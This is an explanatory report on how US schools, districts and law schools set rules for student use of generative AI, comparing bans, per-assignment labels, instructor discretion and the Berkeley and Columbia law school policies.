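Brooklyn Collaborative School lets the rules vary by teacher and assignment. Administrators ask teachers to put a "traffic light" on each task. Green lists a few uses of AI that are clearly allowed, yellow lists some that call for caution, and red lists some that are clearly off limits.

For the *Gatsby* essay, a teacher might label background on the 1920s green, comments on a draft yellow and help with the thesis red. For a lesson on revising, she might label comments on a draft red, because that is the skill she wants students to practice. East Side's rule treats both assignments the same way. With labels, a teacher can fit the rules to the purpose of each task, and students see them when they need them, which probably won't happen with a 12-page policy.

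They also make more work for teachers, who have to consider the likely uses of AI for every assignment. Students with six or seven teachers may get different answers to the same question. A short list can't cover every use. If a student wants help finding sources for a history paper and the label doesn't mention it, she has to guess whether it's allowed. Educators disagreed about that example, since students may learn something from finding sources themselves.

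Yellow is the hardest color to enforce. A student who asks AI for comments on her draft and accepts every suggestion may not have been very cautious, but it would be hard to call her a cheater when the label allowed her to ask. Students can also ignore the labels, a weakness Corbin and colleagues see in all traffic-light schemes. East Side's ban has the same weakness, so the choice between the two approaches depends more on how well students understand the rule and how closely it fits the assignment.

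Neither approach settles what to do about students who didn't know they were using AI, which is now part of ordinary email and search. Chalkbeat found that schools weren't always sure what consequences to apply.

### What teachers changed

In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cited, more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI. In the same poll, 57% thought AI made it harder to tell what students know, and 55% thought students mostly used it as a shortcut to avoid work.

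Administrators gave Paige Wyatt, who taught high school English, plenty of advice on using AI to plan lessons but no help dealing with cheating. She bought detection tools with her own money. Some of her students pasted in text from Google's AI summaries, while others learned to disguise AI writing with QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool. Wyatt quit last year, partly because of AI. She told Chalkbeat that she wanted "real consequences" for students and workshops for students and teachers.

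The most common change in the classroom is a return to handwriting. Jessica Radin, who teaches social studies at The Beacon School in Manhattan, had her students do all their writing in class for a semester. In-class essays are shorter and take time away from teaching, but Radin was pleasantly surprised by how well she got to know her students' writing. The essays could also give her reliable samples to compare with a suspicious take-home essay.

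Beacon also now has applicants write their admissions essay in person, because of concerns about both AI and paid tutors. Supervision addresses both, while a rule about AI would not have covered tutoring.

Adam Stevens, the Brooklyn Tech teacher who argued in 2023 for giving students work worth doing, knows he can't check every assignment for AI use. He now looks for questions with a personal element that students will find "too important for them to feed into a chatbot". He also warns them that relying on AI will put them at a disadvantage in college. This approach takes no class time, but it works only on students he can persuade.

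Christopher Harris, who directs a regional school library system in western New York, suggests replacing some written work with oral assignments. Teachers could also grade the process, for example by asking students to explain how they responded to feedback on a project. Either would show a teacher more of the student's thinking than a finished essay does. But a teacher with 120 students who spent ten minutes talking to each would need 20 hours for a single assignment.

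These changes don't require anyone to define cheating with AI, which may be part of their appeal. But students do less long, independent writing as a result, and teachers who still assign research papers have to decide what help to allow.

### Bans in other districts and the Chicago pledge

Districts smaller than New York and Los Angeles have also restricted access to AI. Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, reported that districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, though some allowed approved platforms under a teacher's supervision. Williamsburg Charter High School in Brooklyn banned ChatGPT on its devices, according to Jeremiah Dickerson, a senior there, who doubted that the ban would work or prepare him for a college where AI was everywhere.

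In July, the school board in Beverly Hills, a city almost surrounded by Los Angeles, voted unanimously for a grade-by-grade framework. It limits screen time for younger students and expands AI instruction for older ones, according to *Beverly Hills Schools Approve AI, Tech Framework* (2026). By contrast, high school students in Los Angeles lost access to generative AI on their school devices seven weeks later.

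In Chicago, the parent advocacy group Illinois Families for Public Schools wanted a longer and broader ban, and asked candidates in the November school board election to pledge a three-year moratorium on generative AI. Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026) reported that the ban would apply to teachers as well as students, unlike those in New York and Los Angeles. The pledge also called for limits on screen time, a chief privacy officer and a ban on collecting biometric data such as voice recordings.

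About half of the candidates signed, some with doubts. Debby Pope, a board member and retired educator, signed because she worried about students' ability to think and write, but was concerned that an outright ban could keep schools from teaching them how AI works. Ellen Rosenfeld shared many of the group's concerns but didn't want to commit herself for years and wasn't sure the board had the authority to impose such a policy. Janice Jackson, a former head of the Chicago schools, called an outright ban "unproductive" and thought students who never learned to use AI would fall behind peers in richer districts.

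The district considered giving high school students access to Google's Gemini but dropped the plan, which the group's director, Cassie Creswell, counted as an early success. Officials said they put the plan on hold in May after hearing from teachers. The first signatures on the group's scorecard, Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates* (2026), date from August, so the pledge can't have caused that decision, although earlier lobbying might have helped.

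Jessica Biggs, who signed on 7 August, won the board presidency in November. At least five winners of district seats had also signed, based on the scorecard and the election-night results in *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026). Two incumbents who had signed lost to challengers who hadn't responded to the group. The challengers greatly outspent them, so these defeats are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

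The pledge has not yet led to a moratorium. The new 21-member board takes office in January 2027, and AI may not be its first concern. In WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago’s First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026), Biggs's stated priorities are the district's finances and early reading and math.

None of the pledge's four commitments deals with cheating. If the board adopts the moratorium, Chicago will still need a rule for the essays students write at home. The district has had some high school students drafting a Student AI Playbook since the summer.

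## Universities that leave the rule to each instructor

Universities usually leave AI rules to instructors on purpose, while many school districts leave them to teachers because they haven't written any themselves. A typical university has one integrity code that prohibits unauthorized assistance for all students, and each instructor states in the syllabus or assignment instructions what assistance is authorized. A student who gets an outline from ChatGPT may therefore be cheating in one course and following the rules in another.

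*Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) examined the leading public university, or flagship, in each of the 50 states. All 50 let each course set its own rule on student use of AI. Seventeen mention AI in their integrity codes, and the other 33 rely on broader wording about unauthorized assistance. Forty-four give instructors sample syllabus statements, which typically range from a ban to open use. Fifteen require students to disclose their use of AI, and 34 recommend disclosure or leave it to the instructor.

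LaFrance collected roughly 400 policies and guidance pages from the universities' websites, searching in January 2025 and updating the collection that August. The figures therefore exclude anything that changed in 2026. They also cover only what universities publish, and instructors might not follow that guidance.

In *Investigating the higher education institutions' guidelines and policies*, An, Yu and James (2025) studied the top 50 US universities, both public and private. They used software to group words that tend to occur together (topic modeling) and looked for recurring ideas in the documents (thematic analysis). They found that 94% of the universities had faculty guidelines stressing the importance of setting AI policies for each course and communicating them to students.

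That figure is the share of universities that give this advice. It doesn't measure how many instructors take it or how many courses allow AI. The EDU Ledger cited the study to show that most universities avoid a single campus-wide rule, but LaFrance's count is more direct evidence of that, at least for public flagships.

Some universities have considered a general AI policy and decided against it. The University of Idaho's recommendations, which LaFrance quotes, favor maintaining guidance over writing a specific policy. Work outside a course can be an exception. The University of Georgia's Graduate School, for example, restricts AI in theses and dissertations unless the student has explicit approval.

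### The State University of New York's policy

The 64-campus State University of New York (SUNY) adopted an AI policy in 2026 that does not change who makes most decisions about coursework. According to the SUNY Board of Trustees' *Minutes of a Meeting* (2026), the board approved the policy on 30 April at a 14-minute special meeting, held mostly in closed session. Chancellor John B. King Jr. described it as a risk-based framework for evaluating AI tools.

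The policy applies to SUNY's state-operated campuses, and the board only recommended it to the community colleges. EdTech's *What SUNY's Systemwide AI Policy Means for Public University IT Leaders* (2026) dates the policy to May and treats all 64 campuses as bound by it, but the minutes contradict both points.

SUNY campuses have until 31 December to adopt or update their policies, with a possible two-month extension. At a minimum, they must set out who is responsible for what, provide training on safe and responsible use, and add safeguards to their purchasing so that AI tools don't expose SUNY's data or produce biased results. They must also distinguish between teaching, research and administration, and supervise riskier systems more closely. They don't need a separate AI document. Jesse Sloman, SUNY's chief information security officer, told EdTech that campuses should consider how AI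 fits into their existing policies.

These requirements mostly concern the software a campus buys and the data it holds. *SUNY's AI Policy Has Two Strategic Blind Spots*, from On EdTech, points out that the words "cheating", "plagiarism", "integrity", "assessment" and "authorship" don't appear in the policy. The policy leaves rules about AI in teaching to shared governance, through which faculty help run a university. It adds that any such rules "should take care not to limit creativity and experimentation in teaching".

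SUNY campuses tend to leave the decision to instructors. Four days after the board's vote, the university senate at Stony Brook, one of SUNY's largest campuses, adopted a *Statement of Principles Guiding Informed and Responsible Adoption and Use*. The statement lets faculty "retain autonomy in determining appropriate AI use" in their courses, though they should have a teaching reason for what they allow or restrict. They may not fail a student's work solely because they suspect AI. A SUNY faculty guide quotes the University at Buffalo's position that it has "no universal policy about student use of artificial intelligence", and cautions that this flexibility could lead to inconsistent rules across the campus. SUNY Canton's *AI Syllabus Statement Examples* gives instructors wording for limited or open use, with a requirement to cite anything that came from AI.

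SUNY's central administration is also working on AI through individual courses. In August, provost Melur Ramasubramanian's *Call for Applications* (2026) invited 100 faculty members to join a group that would build discipline-specific AI skills into course learning outcomes. The group could help the instructors who take part, but it won't settle whether students at Buffalo may use chatbots for their homework.

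### Why instructors might need different rules

The main argument for instructor discretion is that assignments teach different things. If a first-year writing course is supposed to teach students to organize an argument, a student who gets her outline from a chatbot misses much of what the course is meant to teach. In a statistics course, she might ask a chatbot to edit a report's prose and still learn all the statistics.

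A sample syllabus statement from Cornell, reprinted in another guide from SUNY, makes this argument directly to students. It prohibits generative AI so that they will master the foundations of the subject, and tells them that AI will probably be part of other courses in their program, so they shouldn't assume the ban applies elsewhere.

Discretion also lets the rules keep up with the software, because instructors can revise a syllabus every semester, while a committee may take a year to change a university's code. LaFrance lists this among the advantages of discretion, along with respect for differences between disciplines.

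Two programming courses can have very different rules that are both sensible. The EDU Ledger suggests that a computer science program could teach students to use coding assistants, AI tools that write and edit code, and still require them to show that they understand the resulting code.

In a hypothetical second-year course, students build a booking system for a restaurant. The instructor allows coding assistants and asks each student for a short note on how they used them. A week later, each student meets the instructor and explains, without the assistant, what the program does when two customers request the last table at the same moment. The instructor then changes a requirement, so that unconfirmed bookings expire after 15 minutes, and asks the student to find the code that has to change.

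A student who accepted whatever the assistant produced will probably get stuck, but one who relied on it heavily and still read and tested the code can do well, and should in this course. AI detectors perform badly on code, but the instructor doesn't need one.

But the conversation doesn't show that the student could have written the program alone, because understanding code is easier than writing it. The instructor of the introductory course might ban AI assistants completely, since students who have never written a loop will have trouble judging one that AI wrote. Imposing either rule on both courses would make one of them worse.

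Instructors of programming courses may get less help from their universities than writing instructors do. PsyPost's *Most top US research universities now encourage generative AI use* describes a study by Nora McDonald and colleagues of the guidance on generative AI at 116 research universities. Most of the guidance concerned writing, and the guidance on code tended to be vague.

### Conflicting rules

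A student with five courses may have five AI rules to follow, or more if the rules vary by assignment. Under draft principles from SUNY New Paltz, students need to understand the expectations "of each assignment in each course for each professor". Gecker reports that some educators welcome Grammarly for checking grammar, while others forbid it because it also offers to rewrite sentences.

Rebekah Fitzsimmons, who chairs the AI faculty advising committee at a college of Carnegie Mellon University, told Gecker that AI had caused a huge increase in integrity violations there, but that students often didn't know they had done anything wrong. One of her examples was the student whose translation tool changed his wording. Instructors have some flexibility when they think a violation was unintentional, but they have also become more hesitant to raise violations because they fear accusing someone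 unfairly. A student who never hears about a mistake may repeat it with a stricter instructor.

Universities usually advise students to ask if they are unsure. This is reasonable, but LaFrance notes that it favors students who already know how a university works and feel comfortable approaching a professor.

On EdTech makes the most forceful case against instructor discretion and accuses SUNY of endorsing the inconsistency that students complain about. It cites the Cal State Student Association, which reported that California State University students repeatedly asked for a consistent classroom policy. In the association's survey, 64% of students generally agreed that AI had helped their learning, but 61.4% generally disagreed that their professors encouraged them to use it in coursework, and 66.8% generally disagreed that their professors taught them to use it effectively.

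The percentages are weaker evidence of inconsistent rules than the students' own accounts. If every Cal State professor banned AI, the rules would be consistent, but most students would still report that their professors didn't encourage it. The survey more clearly shows a lack of instruction, which a uniform rule wouldn't necessarily fix.

Other students appear less confused. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) cites an Inside Higher Ed survey in which 87% of students said they knew when to use generative AI, 41% because of the syllabus and another 35% because their instructors had discussed it in class. This suggests that most students can cope with rules that vary if someone explains them. But students who have misunderstood a rule will also say they know it, and the Carnegie Mellon student probably thought he knew the rule.

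On EdTech's suggestions include a minimum standard for what a syllabus must disclose, common categories for permitted, restricted and required uses, and consistent expectations within each degree program. It doesn't propose the same rule for every course. LaFrance similarly recommends shared baselines for disclosure, attribution and student responsibility. SUNY could have required every syllabus to state a rule while letting each professor choose it, which seems unlikely to limit experimentation in teaching.

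### A shared template

Sabourin describes a small private university that adopted much of this approach, then checked more than 3,300 syllabi over five semesters to see how instructors applied it. In 2023 the university gave every instructor the same text, which told students to disclose and cite their use of AI and check its output. Instructors were to leave that text unchanged and add one of three statements, which prohibited, permitted or required AI in the course.

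Many instructors wanted different rules for different assignments, so from fall 2024 the university asked them to specify what they required, allowed or prohibited for each assignment rather than for the whole course. It also allowed all students to use AI for certain purposes, including personal study and brainstorming. The *Gatsby* student could presumably have asked ChatGPT for ideas there without checking first, but she would still have had to check the rule for the outline.

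| Semester | AI prohibited throughout the course | Prohibited for some work only | Required for at least some work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | 57% | not an option | 3% |
| Spring 2024 | 52% | not an option | 3% |
| Fall 2024 | 32% | 20% | 5% |
| Spring 2025 | 34% | 18% | 4% |
| Fall 2025 | 23% | 36% | 8% |

Sabourin emphasizes the fall in complete bans from 57% to 23%. Part of this drop comes from a change in the form, since in 2023 instructors had no way to record a ban on AI for just one essay. Fall 2024 and fall 2025 are fairer to compare because the options were the same. Complete bans still fell between those terms, from 32% to 23%, but the share of courses that prohibited AI for at least some work rose from 52% to 59%. Instructors seem to have become more specific rather than simply more permissive.

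The number of courses that required AI rose from 14 to 79, which Sabourin calls a more than fivefold increase. The sample also grew, so the share of courses that required AI rose less, from 3% to 8%.

For students, the most useful change may be that the number of syllabi without any AI policy fell from 107 to 23, even though the later sample was larger. A university can leave the choice of policy to instructors and still get nearly all of them to make one. Sabourin counted only policies, so the study doesn't show whether fewer students then broke the rules by accident. Sabourin suggests student feedback as a topic for future research.

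The template also doesn't help if the instructor's rule is unclear. A student told that "AI is permitted for brainstorming" still has to decide when brainstorming ends and outlining begins, as does a high school student given a yellow label.

### Changes to homework and exams

An instructor who bans AI in the syllabus still has to rely on students to obey. In the summer of 2025, Fitzsimmons helped write new guidelines at Carnegie Mellon, where faculty learned that a blanket ban "is not a viable policy" unless they also change how they teach and assess students. This is an unusual limit on instructors' discretion, because they can still ban AI but are expected not to rely on trust alone.

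Many of them had started to do so by that September, according to Gecker. A lot of faculty were giving up take-home exams. Some had gone back to pen-and-paper tests in class, and others had flipped their courses so that students did the homework in the classroom. Emily DeJeu, who teaches communication at the business school, replaced written homework with quizzes that students take in class on laptops, in a browser that locks them into the quiz. She thought it unreasonable to expect great discipline from 18-year-olds.

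Like other in-class work, DeJeu's quizzes leave little room for long drafts and revision. The booking-system course leaves more, because students still do the long project at home and the instructor only has to check that they understand it. An instructor could do the same with a research paper by asking the student why she chose one source over another, or what she cut from an earlier draft.

When universities leave the rule to instructors, instructors also have to do this work. LaFrance notes that faculty differ in their knowledge of AI and their capacity to redesign assessments. Class size matters too, since a professor can talk to each of 20 students about a paper but not to each of 300.

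Supervision has critics within universities too. In its statement, Stony Brook University asks faculty to avoid or reduce proctoring and AI detection that lack transparency or intrude on privacy. This objection applies more strongly to software that monitors students at home through their webcams than to a handwritten exam in a lecture hall, where students can see how the instructor is watching them. The university also asks instructors not to burden students in ways the learning objectives don't justify, so an instructor who replaces a term paper with a three-hour exam should be able to explain what the exam is meant to test.

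## Berkeley Law's default ban on AI in graded work

Like most universities, Berkeley Law lets instructors set their own AI rules, but a strict default applies in courses where they don't. Since the summer of 2026, the default has barred students from using AI to plan, write, polish or translate anything they hand in for credit, according to the policy text quoted by LawNext. It also bars any use of AI in exams. The school has 1,120 students, according to GovTech's *Plagiarism Issues Prompt UC Berkeley Law School to Ban AI*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story.

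### What the rule prohibits

The policy gives unusually specific examples. The table draws on accounts in LawNext, Daily Journal and ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students*.

| Banned act | Example |
|---|---|
| Conceptualizing | Asking AI to brainstorm a topic or thesis |
| Outlining | Asking AI to propose a structure for a paper |
| Drafting | Asking AI for a paragraph that summarizes a legal rule |
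| Revising | Asking AI to find repetitive passages |
| Editing | Asking AI to correct grammar |
| Translating | Having AI turn a paper written in another language into English |

At Berkeley, the *Gatsby* student would have broken the rule three times, by using AI for the idea, the outline and the smoother wording. Nobody would have to decide how much help is too much, a question New York and Los Angeles left open. *Inside Berkeley Law's New AI Policy*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, says this clarity helps students, even if readers would set different limits.

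When researching a paper, students may use AI only to identify sources, such as cases, statutes and secondary literature, and they must check those sources themselves. A student writing about police drones could ask a chatbot which courts have ruled on drone searches, but could not ask it for a paragraph on what those courts decided.

Students also may not upload course materials, including assignments, readings, slides and class recordings, to generative AI systems. Outside graded work, they may use AI to tutor themselves, prepare for class and work on law journals, Chris Hoofnagle said in a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026). These rules fit together awkwardly, because a student may ask a chatbot to explain a doctrine before class but may not upload an assigned case that the chatbot can probably find online.

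The rules for exam preparation are also unclear. According to GovTech, students may use AI for study guides but may not ask it for an outline to use in a future exam. Law students usually condense each course into an outline before the final exam, and that outline can easily also be their study guide.

Instructors may depart from the default rule in writing and with appropriate notice, but they must then require students to disclose any authorized AI use. ABA Journal wrote that professors can "seek exemptions", but Hoofnagle said the dean doesn't review these decisions and professors don't have to justify them. The exception is meant partly for courses on using AI in legal practice, which generally enroll students close to graduation. Jonathan Glater, another Berkeley law professor, told the Chronicle that prohibiting AI in such an advanced class would be "weird", but that a strict ban made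 sense in an introductory one.

Students who are unsure whether a particular use of AI is allowed must ask the instructor and get a written answer first. That answer helps protect them if the instructor later remembers the conversation differently.

### Why the school replaced its 2023 policy

Berkeley was one of the first law schools to make rules for ChatGPT. Hoofnagle and two colleagues wrote its original policy in about a month, and the school introduced it on 14 April 2023, shortly before final exams, according to Zaretsky (2023), in *T14 Law School Is One Of First To Set Guidelines*. GovTech dates the policy to 2024. Students could use AI for research and to correct grammar, but not in exams or to compose assignments. They also could not use it to plagiarize, which Berkeley defined as repackaging others' ideas. Having ChatGPT draft a paper and then rewording it already violated the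 honor code.

The new policy therefore changes drafting less than the help students get before and after it. Under the old policy, students could use AI to brainstorm before drafting and to correct their grammar afterward. Hoofnagle said the administration had told the faculty that these permissions had become a "get out of jail free" card. Students accused of plagiarism replied that they had only corrected their grammar, but the correction had changed the paper.

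Some students who said they had used AI only to correct grammar may have been telling the truth. A student would ask for grammar corrections and get back a substantially altered paper, sometimes with changed quotations, according to The Law Reporters' *Berkeley School of Law Tightens AI Curbs as Debate Grows Over Chatbots* (2026). The Carnegie Mellon student who used DeepL had the same problem. It is worse in a law paper, where an argument may depend on the exact words of a statute. Berkeley also had trouble telling these students apart from those who had asked for a rewrite and falsely said they had only wanted grammar corrections.

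Brainstorming caused a different problem. Hoofnagle said that students would announce in their papers that they had found a solution to a legal problem while talking to ChatGPT, when someone else had already published it. He considers this plagiarism. It is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, because the students disclosed the chatbot and still failed to credit the person who had the idea, not knowing that person existed.

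The old policy treated grammar and research as separate from writing. That distinction also became harder to defend once models could produce a whole paper.

GovTech reports that teachers were also still getting papers that cited cases they had never heard of, evidently invented by AI. But Hoofnagle told the Chronicle that the typical problem was poor legal analysis of real cases. He attributed this partly to students being allowed to brainstorm with a chatbot, which let them use its judgment in place of their own.

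The review began in fall 2025, after a rise in misconduct cases involving alleged AI use. More students may have been breaking the rules, or professors may have been looking harder for violations, or both.

### Invented citations as evidence

Under the new policy, a citation to a source that doesn't exist "will raise a presumption of prohibited AI use". The professor doesn't have to prove where the false citation came from. The presumption stands unless someone produces evidence against it, so the student has to explain the citation.

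The starting point is sound, since a professor can look up a case but can't check a detector's score. Practicing lawyers also cite invented cases. GovTech cites a count of nearly 1,400 cases, 957 of them in the United States, in which courts found that someone had used AI to cite nonexistent or misrepresented cases.

But the policy presumes prohibited AI use from an invented case, which is evidence only that the student used AI. Students may use AI to find cases, and chatbots sometimes make cases up. LawFuel's *Berkeley Law’s AI Crackdown vs. Reality* (2026) describes the school as letting students find cases with AI but assuming they cheated if a case doesn't exist. The table shows how the presumption would apply to five hypothetical students.

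| What the student does | Is the AI use prohibited? | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI write the paper and leaves in an invented case | Yes | Yes |
| Has AI write the paper and replaces the invented cases with real ones | Yes | No |
| Takes the thesis and outline from AI, then writes the paper herself | Yes | No |
| Copies an AI summary that misreads a real case | Yes | No |
| Asks AI for relevant cases and cites an invented one without checking | No | Yes |

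The presumption catches cheaters only if they are careless, and it doesn't catch the bad analysis of real cases that Hoofnagle called typical. The last student failed in her duty to check her sources, but she used AI only as the policy allows. She might clear herself by showing the professor the chat in which she asked for cases, so students who use AI for research would be wise to save their chats.

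Stanford Law School's rule has less of this overlap. Students can't use AI to generate citations for submitted work unless they disclose the plan in advance and the instructor approves it in writing. An AI-invented citation in a Stanford paper is therefore more likely to come from a prohibited use of AI.

### How far the school can enforce the ban

When the policy came out, nearly everyone who commented on it seemed to agree that enforcement would be "difficult if not impossible", according to TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Hoofnagle called policing AI a "Sisyphean task" and told Reuters, "I'm not sure it's going to work", but he thought the school couldn't ignore the problem.

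The ban is easier to enforce than the policy it replaced when a student admits to using AI, because using it even just to correct grammar is now a violation. Derek Bruff, who writes about teaching, similarly says in *Making sense of school-wide AI policies* that a blanket policy probably makes enforcement simpler. But a student who denies using AI and checks her citations is as hard to catch as before.

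Besides the ban, the school has turned a number of take-home exams into proctored, in-person exams on software that locks down the student's laptop. This is a structural change in Corbin and colleagues' sense. The ban matters most for papers, where the school still depends on students' honesty.

Even honest students will have trouble avoiding AI completely. Hoofnagle acknowledged that ordinary searches on Lexis and Westlaw, the main legal databases, now return AI-written summaries, and that the school "obviously can't ban search". A student looking for cases on drone searches may read an AI summary of the law before writing her own. She didn't ask for it, so she hasn't done what the policy's example describes.

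Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern's law school, expects unfair enforcement. He told Daily Journal that detectors are unreliable and that professors make subjective assumptions about what AI writing looks like. He also said the ban on grammar and translation tools could fall hardest on international students, non-native speakers and first-generation students. That would be true even if the school caught every violation, because students who write fluent English lose very little without grammar correction.

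JURIST's *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson*, by Donald Tobin, a former dean of Maryland's law school, and Samuel Irwin, a student there, calls the grammar ban "cruel" to students with dyslexia and compares it to banning glasses in an exam. Tobin and Irwin acknowledge that these students can request accommodations, but object to making them ask.

I think the school could meet much of this objection without going back to the 2023 policy.

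Berkeley Law could allow tools that mark errors for the student to fix and still ban tools that rewrite sentences. The trouble Hoofnagle described came from rewriting, and a spelling checker doesn't rewrite a student's paper.

### Seth Chandler's objections

TaxProf Blog quotes objections of varying strength. The policy's harshest critic is Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, who called it "awful" and urged other schools not to copy it.

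Chandler's complaint that the policy exempts faculty is weak, because the rule exists to make students practice legal reasoning, and professors aren't earning credit for learning it. New York City also lets teachers use AI for work that its younger students must do without it.

His argument is stronger when he calls the ban on uploading course materials an intellectual property rule "wearing AI clothing". The ban does serve academic integrity when it covers assignments, because it makes it harder for students to have a chatbot complete them. But a student who uploads the assigned reading and asks for practice questions is studying, which the policy otherwise encourages, so the ban on uploading readings and slides seems to protect the materials more than the student's thinking.

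Chandler also argues that the policy regulates the medium a student uses rather than her mental work. It lets her find her thesis in a law review article but not in a chatbot's reply, even though she didn't think of it first in either case. The two sources do differ in practice, because the article has an author she can cite and an argument she has to read, while a chatbot can fit the idea to her assignment and write the next step as well.

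He told Reuters that students should be free to use AI to "understand doctrine, generate hypotheticals, test arguments and prepare for class". The policy already permits most of this outside graded work. The main exception is testing an argument for a paper. This is one of the more useful ways for writers to use a chatbot, but also one of the easiest ways for them to avoid doing the thinking themselves.

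Finally, Chandler rejects the defense that the ban is "only a default", arguing that the prohibition is what students will fear and employers will read. Tobin and Irwin also think defaults shape a school's culture. Defaults tend to stay in place, if only because many instructors never get around to changing them. But Berkeley professors can opt out without anyone's approval, so the ban's reach depends on how many do.

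Default bans were also not new. ABA Journal's *Profs trade notes as law schools write generative AI policies* reports that around the start of 2024, Northwestern, where Linna teaches, prohibited students from using generative AI to "produce, derive or assist in creating" anything they submitted, unless the instructor allowed it. Berkeley's policy drew more attention partly because it specified how the ban applies to brainstorming and grammar.

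### Preparation for legal practice

Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer and journalist who writes LawNext, thinks the larger problem is that students don't get to practice catching AI's mistakes. Lawyers have to notice when AI invents a citation or buries the strongest argument in an outline, and he argues that they learn this only by doing it. A missed error lowers a student's grade in law school, but in practice it can lose a client's case. Tobin and Irwin make the same argument, and say that a school with such a ban has "exported the learning curve to the students’ employers".

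Hoofnagle agrees that lawyers need these skills. He told Business Insider that law firms expect graduates to be proficient with AI, and that students come back from summer internships asking for courses on it. But he told the Times that students need to learn case analysis and argument first, because otherwise they won't recognize good argumentation when a model produces it. He compared the ban to not giving a second grader a calculator. Howard Wasserman, a law professor at Florida International University, wrote that the policy "should be the model for us all".

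Both sides want graduates who can judge AI's work, but they disagree about whether students develop that judgment by working without AI first. That is a question for experiments on learning, and the comparison with calculators doesn't settle it. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can give a fluent but wrong answer even when someone uses it correctly. Its users therefore need basic skills more, but they also have more to learn about the tool itself.

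Some of the critics' evidence is weaker than it looks. Tobin and Irwin point out that every lawyer sanctioned by a court for AI-fabricated material trained without AI. But so did nearly every other practicing lawyer, including the great majority who have never been sanctioned. Showing that AI training prevents such mistakes would require comparing lawyers who had it with lawyers who didn't.

Ambrogi's own example also conflicts less with Berkeley's policy than he suggests. He proposes an assignment where students critique and correct a deliberately flawed brief written by AI. The policy binds students, not faculty, so a professor could generate the brief and have the class correct it without AI, and no exception would be needed. Students would need an exception only to question the chatbot themselves or ask it for a better draft.

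His objection to the policy's breadth is stronger. Hoofnagle told the Times that the idea was to protect the formation of first-year students, but the default covers all three years, including third-year students who have already learned to analyze a case. Still, a ban limited to the first year would miss many of the long research papers that Hoofnagle worries about, because law students mostly write those later.

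Texas Law is trying to teach both kinds of skill. According to Bloomberg Government, it moved most exams into the classroom but also planned to give every student a license for leading AI models and to add AI learning goals to required courses, starting with first-year legal research and writing. Tobin and Irwin note that Berkeley's legal writing class also includes some teaching about AI and that the school has developed a course of study on the subject. But depending on which courses she picks, a Berkeley student can probably graduate with much less practice using AI on graded work than a Texas student.

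### Consequences for admission to the bar

A cheating finding can come up again when a law student applies for a license. Before licensing an applicant, the State Bar of California decides whether she has good moral character, which includes honesty, candor and trustworthiness. Many states call this a character and fitness review. In California, the applicant must prove her good character, according to the State Bar's *Instructions for Application for Determination of Moral Character*.

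Applicants to the California bar must disclose any finding that they violated a school's honor code, including as undergraduates, along with any warning, probation, suspension or other discipline, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Orion Newby's only penalty for plagiarism was a workshop, but if the court had not annulled the finding, he would have had to report it in any future application.

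Concealing a violation would be risky. The State Bar sends confidential questionnaires to applicants' law schools, and Erin Joyce, a professional responsibility lawyer, said in Daily Journal's *Law students protest activities could become troublesome for bar admittance* that the bar gets discipline files directly from the schools. Candor is central to the decision, so hiding a minor violation could do more harm than the violation itself. Applicants must also report anything new within 30 days until they take the attorney's oath, so they would have to report even a finding from their last semester.

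No single act automatically disqualifies an applicant. State Bar of California's *Factors and Conduct* lists the severity, timing and frequency of misconduct, and any efforts at rehabilitation, among the considerations. Under the California statute in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6060.1*, discipline by a university or accredited law school can't be the sole basis for denying admission unless the violation involved moral turpitude or led to criminal prosecution. Moral turpitude roughly means serious dishonesty or other conduct that violates basic moral standards.

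Under Berkeley's rule, that exception could mean different outcomes for students who violated the same policy. A student who submits a chatbot's paper as her own and then lies about it has acted deceitfully, which the State Bar treats as a form of moral turpitude. Another student might break the policy without trying to deceive anyone, by having AI fix her commas because her college allowed it. The statute would probably protect her from rejection on that ground alone, but she would still have to disclose and explain the finding, and the review, which takes at least six months or so, could take longer.

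Stakes this high may deter students even if the school rarely catches anyone. They may also make professors reluctant to report cases they aren't sure about, as some at Carnegie Mellon already are.

They are also a reason to apply the presumption about invented citations carefully. A student who asked AI for cases, failed to check one and didn't save the chat may be unable to show that her AI use was permitted. Her careless footnote could then lead to an honor code finding that she has to report to the State Bar. The footnote does prove that she failed to verify a source, so a professor could instead lower her grade for that and bring an honor code case only with further evidence, such as her inability to explain the argument in her own paper.

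## Columbia Law's rule that students answer for every argument

Columbia Law School loosened its AI rule in the summer of 2026, while Berkeley tightened its own. Columbia's interim policy of August 2025, reprinted in the school's *Academic Rules and Procedures*, didn't let students draft graded work with the help of generative AI, even if they recorded exactly how they had used it. The default policy that replaced it on 1 August 2026 lets students ask AI for better phrasing and for criticism of their arguments, but they must bear "full intellectual responsibility" for what they submit and be able to explain and defend every proposition in it.

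### Why the school rejected a blanket ban

Columbia's task force had to work out how students could learn both to reason without AI and to use it fluently. It concluded that they need ways of thinking that will stay useful as the technology changes, since the tools they train on now may be obsolete by the time they graduate. That is a reason not to build a curriculum around today's chatbots, though a school could accept it and still ban them.

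The argument against a ban is that lawyers already use AI for research, due diligence and drafting memos, and use it well only if they think well. According to Columbia Law School's *Faculty Experts on Generative AI, Legal Education, and the Future*, the dean, Daniel Abebe, told students in November 2025 that he expected public interest and government employers to change along with law firms, because they too would have to use resources efficiently. Abebe wrote in *2026–2027 Academic Policy on Student Use of AI* that the policy "neither imposes a blanket prohibition on AI, nor endorses its unrestricted use".

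Columbia expects students to learn legal analysis and AI skills together, whereas Berkeley puts legal analysis first. Columbia does allow stricter rules in the first year. It also considers differences between courses part of the training, since lawyers will meet different rules in practice. That argument is convenient for a school that lets every instructor choose, but it does little to help a student who has mixed up two syllabi.

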